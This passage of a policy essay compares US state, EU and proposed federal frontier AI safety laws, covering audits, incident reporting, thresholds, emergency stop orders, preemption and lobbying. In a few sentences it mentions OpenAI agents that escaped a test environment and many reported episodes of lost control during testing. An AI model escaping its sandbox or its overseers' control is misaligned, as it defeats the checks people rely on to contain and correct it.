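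The office's source of funding is also unusual. Under section 1428(4), the department charges large developers proportional shares of all its costs of running the act. This protects the office from legislators who might try to cut its funding. Developers don't apply for anything under the act, so they also can't reduce their charges by withdrawing an application. But the statute doesn't cap the costs, so the office can grow and bill a handful of companies rather than taxpayers. Illinois uses a similar charge.

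The AI sections of the Illinois act give the agency no general power to write rules. The agency prescribes forms, recommends changes to the law and identifies federal laws that companies may follow instead. Section 17 sets a stricter test for these substitutes than California does. The federal law must require both independent audits and incident reports, and both must be at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois duties. An agency friendly to the industry therefore could not accept a federal reporting form in place of an audit.

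The European Commission can change far more. It can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold at which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" (Article 51(3)). It can also designate a particular model below the threshold. This allows it to cover a small but dangerous model that a fixed number would miss, but officials then decide about one company at a time, the kind of decision where Buchanan would expect trouble.

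The Commission's power over high-risk uses has tighter limits. It can add a use, such as a new kind of hiring software, only within the eight areas the law lists, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the high-risk uses already listed (Article 7). It can remove a use only if this does not reduce the overall level of protection. An AI safety law could follow the same structure, with the legislature setting the broad areas and the agency adjusting the uses listed within them.

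Discretion in Utah mainly favours companies. The state's AI office can sign a "regulatory mitigation" agreement that gives a company reduced penalties or time to correct violations while it tests a product. A well-connected company could seek one to gain an advantage over its rivals. The agreements are temporary, which makes any favour less valuable, and the office loses its power to grant them if the act expires.

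### Filing a form and asking permission

None of the three frontier laws makes a company wait for an official to approve a model. New York and Illinois come closest. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the agency's costs. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and the people officials should contact. Neither law allows officials to reject the statement because they think a model is unsafe.

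Both laws let officials decide what other information the statement must contain. An office could gradually add safety questions, then treat unsatisfactory answers as a failure to file. A court might reject this. The stated penalty is also only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any company the rule covers. Still, a drafter who wants to prevent the filing requirement from becoming a licence should add a sentence requiring officials to accept any complete statement.

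The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final act dropped the ban. Even the ban would not have required prior approval, because the developer would have judged the risk first and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement later.

The EU does not require approval for general-purpose models either. A developer whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale, but in most cases they do it themselves. Some biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body, which amounts to prior approval by a private evaluator. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model after release (Article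 93). The three state laws give their agencies no comparable power.

### What the public and the state can see

All three states require a large developer to publish a safety framework and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that SB 53 sets no standards for the disclosures, so a developer can choose easy tests.

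*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, treats New York's framework requirement as using California's language, but one small difference may matter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's attorney general should find it easier to sue over a framework with no substance, though "in detail" also gives officials more room to find fault.

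The states also differ on timing. California gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which leaves less room for internal debate about whether it counts. California lets a large developer choose another reasonable schedule for its internal-risk summaries, while the other two states require the agency to agree to it. But New York and Illinois copied California's narrow definition of an incident, so it is doubtful that their laws would have required a report on the Hugging Face attack either.

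Penalties for hiding an incident look small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so if officials discover one hidden incident in ten, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, which raises the maximum expected penalty to $300,000 at the same detection rate. A developer with $500 million in revenue could easily lose more than that from one embarrassing report.

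All three states, however, exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a company may lose little by reporting incidents honestly. The public sees only anonymised totals once a year and has to rely on officials to act on reports it cannot read. This may be a fair trade for protecting details that could help an attacker, but it also means an agency friendly to the industry could do nothing about the reports without anyone noticing.

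The laws are weaker for developers that pass the computing threshold but have less than $500 million in revenue. When such a company releases a model, it must publish its website address, the languages the model supports, the intended uses and similar facts, but not a risk assessment. It must also report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three acts, the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue would face no specific fine.

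California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

### Who chooses the auditor

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer could lawfully report that they took no part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues identify the annual independent audit as the Illinois act's main step beyond the other two laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later.

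The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act, which includes following its own framework. It also assesses the developer's internal controls and recommends improvements. It doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer whose framework promises little can pass.

The Illinois General Assembly wrote several protections into Section 10(d). The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it directly and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois doesn't license auditors, assign them or send anyone to repeat their work.

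This is fairly close to the system in Gujarat before the experiment, since the auditor still has an incentive to keep the developer as a client and has no licence that could be revoked. The financial-interest rule might cover consulting work for the same developer, but the act does not define "financial interest". It also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can join the developer.

Officials may also struggle to check the auditors. The company publishes the report with redactions, and Section 10(d)(4) gives the agency and the attorney general access to a redacted version on request. Yet Section 15 exempts any *unredacted* audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests they would sometimes have one. A clear right for officials to read the full report would resolve this ambiguity and make back-checks possible.

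On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which concerns the registration of AI auditors. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how an evaluator can apply, what qualifications it needs, and how it can lose its designation. Under section 8898.4, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in the state.

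Earlier versions offered developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version. At first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. A developer with a certificate from one of these bodies would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care, similar to the weaker protection Ball said he could accept. Later versions dropped the presumption and proposed a new state commission, which the legislature later removed. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill, so the final law is a reduced version of the plan Fathom campaigns for.

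In the final law, an audit under an approved standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Because a certificate brings so little protection, companies have less reason to lobby over who gets certified, but also less reason to seek certification. The final law also drops the three-year term, so an IVO keeps its designation until the agency suspends or ends it, which requires officials to act against a body they approved.

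The payment rules resemble those in Illinois. An IVO may charge the company it assesses at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must manage conflicts of interest and report changes in its funding each year. The agency writes most of the detailed criteria, with help from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers may expose each other's self-serving arguments, but they may also share an interest in easy standards. The statute doesn't limit how many seats the industry can have.

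AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March 2026 version, from before the bill passed, which would have required auditors to enrol, banned conflicts of interest and had the state handle reports of misconduct. Unlike the Illinois system, this kind of registration gives auditors a status they could lose.

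California will approve evaluators (IVOs) without requiring frontier developers to hire them, while Illinois will require audits but has no approved auditors. The two systems could complement each other if developers used California's IVOs for their Illinois audits. However, the first audit duty begins on the day California's criteria are due, so there may be no designated IVOs to hire for the first round.

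The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of arrangement. When a biometric system needs an outside certificate, the provider generally chooses and pays a certifying body that a national authority has designated. For general-purpose models, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations (Article 92). These experts don't depend on the developer for their next job, so this arrangement comes closest to the reformed system in Gujarat. But the Commission decides whether to use this power, and if it is reluctant, it could leave models untested for years.

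### The laws side by side

| Law | Expiry or review | What officials may decide alone | Prior approval | Disclosure and checking | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No expiry; yearly review of definitions | Whether a federal incident rule can replace the state's; no power over thresholds | Absent | Public framework and risk summaries; confidential incident reports | No required audit; developers disclose any outside role |
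| New York RAISE Act | No expiry; yearly report from 2028 | Implementing rules and extra reporting duties; no power over thresholds | Absent, but large developers must file and pay before operating | As in California, with a 72-hour incident deadline; no whistleblower provisions | No required audit; developers disclose any outside role |
| Illinois SB 315 | No expiry in the AI provisions; yearly report from 2029 | Forms and equivalent federal laws; no power over thresholds | Absent, but large developers must file and pay before operating | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a published audit report | Developer picks and pays; no licence |
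| California SB 813 | No expiry; regular review of criteria | Most criteria for designating and removing IVOs | Absent for models | IVOs report yearly on methods and funding changes | Voluntary; client pays; state designates |
| California AB 1405 | A 2025 draft would have repealed one of its own sections | Registration of auditors | Absent for models | State registry of auditors | Registry with independence standards |
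| Utah AI Policy Act | Ends 1 July 2027 unless renewed; first date was 1 May 2025 | Temporary relief for individual companies | Absent | Businesses tell consumers about AI in certain situations | Absent |
| EU AI Act | No expiry; regular reviews; delegated powers renew by default every five years | Thresholds in either direction; high-risk uses within fixed areas | Absent for general-purpose models; outside certificate for some biometric systems | Documents and incident reports to the AI Office; public summary of training data | Commission may appoint experts for general-purpose models; provider picks and pays a designated body for some biometric systems |

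## Checking the bills before Congress

Congress can displace state law, so the state rules for frontier developers may not last in their present form. The leading federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Three members of each party sponsor it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will die if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, and Trahan is already rewriting it. The July text is still worth reading closely because it combines licensed evaluators, one-way thresholds and short stop orders, and some of these provisions work against each other.

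### Which harms and companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill's closed list of harms is close to the states' lists and has the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The states' lists cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the bill adds cyber weapons. It excludes lawful federal activity and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

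The bill requires developers to report a broader range of incidents than the state laws do, including any "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted, and so might many of the 80 or more episodes in which OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing. A developer has 72 hours to report once it has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that an agent that left its test environment for a minute was never out of control.

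Duties increase with the size of the developer. The bill counts affiliates, and it measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire a compliance auditor every year; report risks from internal use every three months |
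| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and a supporter of the bill, objects that a company must meet both a spending test and a revenue test to enter a higher tier. A research company could spend $15 billion over three years, sell nothing, and never have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. King would move a company up if it met either test. That would close the gap, but it would also require a full IVO assessment of a big retailer that had trained one model just above the threshold. A test based on spending alone would fit the risk better, because a company's revenue is a poor indicator of what its models can do.

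Penalties are much higher than under the state laws, and they apply to every frontier developer, including those too small for the states to fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a new violation, so hiding an incident for 100 days could cost $100 million. If officials discover one hidden incident in ten, the expected penalty for that delay is up to $10 million, compared with at most $100,000 in California.

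### How narrow the rulemaking power is

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints without a Senate vote. This official has 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the power "narrow".

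The description is accurate about coverage. The Under Secretary can't add a harm to the list or extend the duties to companies below the thresholds, so an official under pressure from a teachers' union would have very little power to widen the coverage.

The Under Secretary has much more freedom over what covered companies must do. The rules for frameworks must address nine listed topics "at a minimum", and the Under Secretary reviews them every year and makes any changes that seem "necessary or appropriate". Other clauses let the Under Secretary require more information in incident reports and write any rule reasonably necessary to run the IVO system. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves an agency flexibility, so courts may not restrain this power much. To make the rulemaking narrow in both respects, a drafter could delete "at a minimum"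 and make the nine topics a closed list.

The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but may not lower them. This prevents the kind of expansion Ball feared under SB 1047, but it conflicts with the bill's own instructions. Each threshold is supposed to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must account for advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. King makes the same complaint and asks Congress to allow changes in either direction. He also wants a model to qualify if it scores high enough on benchmarks that the Commerce Department selects. This would catch efficient but dangerous models, though it would also give companies a reason to lobby over the choice of benchmarks.

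The power to raise thresholds is the easiest part of the bill for companies to exploit. The bill sets no limit on the size of an increase. If the spending test for very large developers rose from $10 billion to $100 billion, for example, some leading companies might no longer need an IVO. The Under Secretary would have to invite comments, publish reasons and wait 180 days, so opponents would have warning. But once an increase takes effect, only Congress can undo it.

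### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Large developers must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks. As in Illinois, the developer picks and pays the auditor, with the same limits on financial interests and fees. The bill is unclear about whether officials can read the full audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted version on request. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the full text. The second clause should entitle officials to the full report, but a company's lawyers would probably cite the first.

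IVOs have the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's safety measures are adequate. Each IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months. The process works as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. The IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
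4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The IVO sends its report to the developer and officials at the same time, which is a useful protection because the developer has no formal chance to soften a finding before officials see it. The developer's own use of its models is also covered, so an IVO could examine a test environment like the one from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

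The bill's standard for adequacy is less reassuring. A model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $200 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The company passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. If the chance is 1.5 percent and a $10 million safeguard would reduce it to 0.5 percent, the safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm, but the company passes without it. A better standard would also require the developer to take every precaution whose cost is small compared with the harm it prevents. The bill's standard also rewards optimistic sales forecasts, and the developer will usually have the best data on sales.

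A developer can also reject the IVO's advice. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or lies in its response, but not one that honestly refuses to make a recommended change. However, the Under Secretary must write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could make some of that advice compulsory. The bill doesn't specify those circumstances, and developers will have a lot to gain from influencing which ones are chosen.

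King expects competition to keep IVOs good at their work because no developer will want one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer may care just as much about avoiding a strict one. There are so few very large developers that an IVO could depend on one or two clients. The bill does not create a common fund or assign clients at random, and it leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary.

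The bill does provide for something like the back-checks in Gujarat. The Under Secretary may order a fresh assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, though the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it. An IVO must lose its licence if models it verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule gives IVOs a reason to look hard for faults, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable one, since a long list protects the licence.

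An IVO has little to lose except its licence, because the bill shields IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim can sue only for death or serious physical injury, and must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Someone whose business is destroyed can't sue the IVO. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and similar products. Without some protection, few evaluators would take the work, since one lawsuit over a $1 billion disaster could bankrupt them. But the shield also covers ordinary carelessness, and credit rating agencies had a similar protection before 2008. Capping damages at several times an IVO's annual fees would have left it some reason to be careful. The bill gives developers no protection from lawsuits, which is a major difference from Ball's plan.

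The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's own audit office, would report to Congress on these problems every year, covering how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry. The GAO is a good choice of reviewer because it doesn't depend on the Commerce Department or on AI companies. Its task is rather narrow, though, since it wouldn't have to examine how the Under Secretary uses the power to raise thresholds or whether the law has made anyone safer. Congress also wouldn't have to vote on the GAO's recommendations.

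### Whether emergency orders are prior approval in another form

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the company has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The order ends after 45 days, in mid-April, or sooner if the Secretary decides the case before then.

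To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with written findings of fact. A final order lasts 90 days, until about mid-July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

A company can release a model without waiting for anyone, so this isn't prior approval in the usual sense. The Secretary also has to show at the hearing that the evidence supports the order. The registration rule is the closest thing to a licence, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model until it has filed a statement and paid a fee. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. Unlike the rules in New York and Illinois, the bill does not expressly let officials add other questions.

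Once an order is in force, however, the affected model is much like one awaiting a licence, because the company has to satisfy the Secretary's conditions before it can proceed. Companies that fear an order may also start showing their models to the department before release, and over time this could become an informal approval process.

The definition of "imminent" makes this more likely. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, a material risk that a model carries today is "present", even if the disaster might be five years away. A court might instead apply the ordinary meaning of "imminent". A drafter could avoid the argument by requiring a substantial chance of the harm within a stated period, such as six months.

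The bill also prevents courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary could therefore stop a product launch for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend it before a judge. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but one delay may be enough to help a rival. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

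In the 30-day stop order described earlier, officials needed a judge's agreement to continue. The FRONTIER Act leaves continuation to the Secretary and makes the company go to court. This is safer if officials move too slowly, but riskier if they favour some companies over others. Such favouritism is plausible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry does not prove that they did, but a drafter has to plan for a Secretary who does have such interests.

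Other clauses make abuse harder. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and publish every final order. No other federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a company can sue if an official tries. An official could still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as export control.

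The Secretary might not have been able to issue an emergency order over the attack on Hugging Face, because that requires finding a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The weak test environment would have had to be dealt with through incident reports and the IVO before the risk reached that level.

### What happened to the expiry date

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much larger proposal. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required disclosure by frontier developers and a form of third-party audit, and protected whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also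 have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. It is less clear whether the disclosure and audit duties would have ended at the same time.

None of the July bill's nine sections sets an expiry date for the developers' duties, the Under Secretary's powers or the displacement of state law. Individual emergency orders expire, but the power to issue them doesn't, as with national emergencies. The bill also no longer includes the whistleblower protections.

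Neither the official summary nor King's sympathetic account of the revision explains why the three-year limit disappeared. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause in response to criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now supports the bill. One plausible explanation for dropping the limit is that it was meant to make a broad freeze on state laws more acceptable, and seemed unnecessary once the freeze was narrower. If so, its removal doesn't reflect a decision that AI rules should be permanent.

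The lack of a sunset clause in the July bill has confused people. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticised the "Frontier AI Act" on 1 December for displacing state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." The July bill would displace state laws indefinitely, which is worse by his reasoning.

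Permanent preemption is much harder to defend than permanent reporting duties, because if companies weaken federal enforcement, the states can't step in until Congress changes the law. Congress could instead make only the preemption clause expire, after, say, five years, and keep the federal duties in force. Companies that dislike having 50 sets of rules would then have a reason to support renewal, and legislators could ask for a stronger federal law in return. If the two sides didn't agree, the federal duties would still apply and the states could regulate again.

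### Preemption and Trahan's revision

Section 9 of the July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers disclose, who audits them, and which incidents they report. States keep their general laws, their rules for people who use AI, their protections for children and their control over what state agencies buy.

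The word "new" is unclear. King describes the clause as displacing new state laws, which suggests that existing ones survive. But according to the official summary, the clause is aimed at state frontier-safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which already exist. If the clause displaces them, it would do so as soon as the bill became law, but developers would not have to publish a federal framework for at least another year. Until then, large developers might have no enforceable duty to publish any framework. Congress could prevent this by naming the laws it wants to displace and delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

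Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties, which begin at 10^26 operations. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, however small. A state couldn't require a developer just below the threshold to disclose catastrophic risks, and the federal government wouldn't require it either. Each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold, more developers would escape both federal and state rules, which would give companies even more reason to lobby for an increase.

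State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports and can sue developers for penalties, so a passive federal agency wouldn't be the only enforcer. But a state can't begin a case while the US Attorney General is suing the same company over the same violation, and a federal case puts an existing state case on hold. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore stall the states by bringing a weak case, then settle it for a small penalty.

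Preemption drew strong opposition from the start. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the June draft within hours. More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

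The July bill won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written" but described its successor as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

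Trahan published a summary of the new version on 19 November. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still not public. The summary calls the new approach "floor preemption". Floor preemption would remove most of the reward for weakening the federal rule, because a company would still have to obey stricter state laws. However, companies would again face different rules in different places, which trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association want a federal law to prevent.

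Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter, a problem that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. California's 15-day limit for reporting incidents is plainly weaker than a 72-hour limit. But a state might require more frequent audits and less detailed reports, and then the answer depends on whether a judge compares the laws as a whole or clause by clause. If the Commerce Department decided, companies would have another official to lobby. The statute could reduce the problem by requiring a clause-by-clause comparison and leaving disputes to the courts.

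The revision may not become law either. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. A president who opposes the bill could veto it.

### Two Senate bills with time limits

Two Senate bills from September 2025 make more use of time limits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. The programme would end after seven years unless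 Congress renewed it.

This is much closer to prior approval than anything in the FRONTIER Act, although the bill doesn't require an official to certify that a model is safe. The department can ask for more information and treat the developer as non-compliant until it's provided, so an official who wanted to delay a release could keep asking questions. A deadline would help, such as one that lets a developer proceed if the department hasn't identified missing information within 60 days.

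The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is right to put an expiry date on the power to block releases. Seven years is long enough to learn whether the tests find anything, but also long enough for a department and a few experienced developers to get used to each other, and for those developers to see the blocking power as protection from newcomers. A review after three or four years, by a body outside the department, would give Congress some evidence before the expiry date.

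Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act is meant to address the opposite concern, that existing federal rules hold AI back. A company could apply through the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver from a rule that obstructs its product, after describing the risks and how it would reduce them. A waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

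Here the time limit works against the company, because the ordinary rule returns if nobody renews the waiver. This should make waivers less valuable as favours. If a company values each year at 90 percent of the year before, as in the earlier example, a two-year waiver is worth 19 percent of a permanent exemption. With all four renewals, it is worth 65 percent. Officials rather than Congress decide on renewal, so a well-connected company could reasonably expect to get most of that value.

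Waivers also go to one company at a time, which is the sort of discrimination Buchanan wanted to rule out. If a rule about warning triangles makes no sense for driverless trucks, waiving it for only one company gives that company an advantage over the rest. Officials could avoid this by making each waiver available to every company that meets the same conditions. The SANDBOX Act would have little effect on catastrophic risk, because very few existing federal rules address it.

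### The bills side by side

| Question | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expires? | Emergency orders, after 45 or 90 days; the duties, powers and preemption are permanent | The testing programme, after seven years unless Congress renews it | Each waiver, after two years, with up to four renewals |
| What may officials decide alone? | Framework and IVO rules; increases in thresholds; emergency orders | What information developers must provide | Which companies get waivers, and whether to renew them |
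| Does a company need permission? | No, but large developers must register, and the Secretary can halt a model | In effect, since it must comply with the testing programme before release | Only to depart from an existing rule |
| What must companies disclose? | Frameworks, model reports and redacted audits to the public; incidents and internal risks to officials | Information about their models to the Department of Energy | The risks of the product and planned safeguards, when they apply |
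| Who checks, and who chooses the checker? | An auditor or licensed IVO that the developer chooses | The Department of Energy | Federal officials who review the application |

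## Judging whether legislatures under industry pressure will write and keep these limits

Whether Trahan's revision passes, and whether a later Congress leaves it alone, depends on legislators whom the AI industry spends heavily to influence. The same goes for a fixed threshold, an expiry date or a rule about who picks the auditor. A public-choice critic can turn this into an objection to the whole idea of writing rules against capture:

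1. Legislatures write these limits, pay the officials who apply them, and can renew, weaken or repeal them.
2. The interests that capture agencies also capture legislatures.
3. A legislature that can pass a strict limit against the industry's wishes is not captured, so it hardly needs the limit.
4. A captured legislature will not pass such a limit, or will drop it when companies ask.
5. The limits are therefore either unnecessary or useless.

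Drafters can't answer this objection by adding another clause, because the legislature could repeal that clause too. But the objection's premises are weaker than they look.

### Whether the premises hold

Legislatures do control these limits, but the United States has 51 legislatures, counting Congress, and a company that has won over one may lose in another. The critic's best point is about money. A hostile Congress could leave every clause of an AI law in place and underfund the office that applies it. Tech Times puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, at about $15 million a year. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, but an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress votes the money separately. New York's charge on large developers protects its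 office from underfunding, unless the state repeals the charge.

The third premise leaves out the possibility that a legislature able to resist industry pressure now may yield to it later. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party has a reason to do so even though he is still sober. A narrow mandate also mostly restrains an agency, not the legislature, and the agency makes hundreds of decisions that even an honest legislature has no time to watch.

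The fourth premise is only partly right, because a captured legislature probably won't pass a strict limit, but keeping one usually requires no vote. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill much more easily than advocates can pass one. A spokesman for an industry-funded group reminded advocates that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues, so they need at least four Republicans. A later majority that wanted to repeal an AI law would usually need 60 votes too.

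Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an even chance of siding with the industry in any two-year Congress, independently of each other. The chance that all three agree to repeal a limit in a given Congress is one in eight, so a permanent limit has about a 51 percent chance of lasting ten years. If the limit needed renewal, all three would have to support it, so it would have only a one in eight chance of surviving the first vote. In practice a single party often holds all three, which makes both repeal and renewal more likely than this, but a limit's survival still depends heavily on whether it expires without renewal.

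Capture can also be partial, contrary to the objection. A legislature under moderate pressure may pass a limit with a loophole, such as a threshold that officials can only raise. That seems more likely than a refusal to pass any limit, and a careful reader of the bill can catch the loophole.

### What the industry's election money bought

The 2026 midterms provide some evidence of how captured Congress is. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its nonprofit arm opposes state ones. Public First wants stricter oversight. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) links Leading the Future to OpenAI and Public First to Anthropic, though the companies have stressed that they are independent of the groups.

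Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, lists $50.1 million in contributions from just four donors between mid-August and the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* puts the 2025 total at more than $125 million, which presumably includes pledges or money elsewhere in the network.

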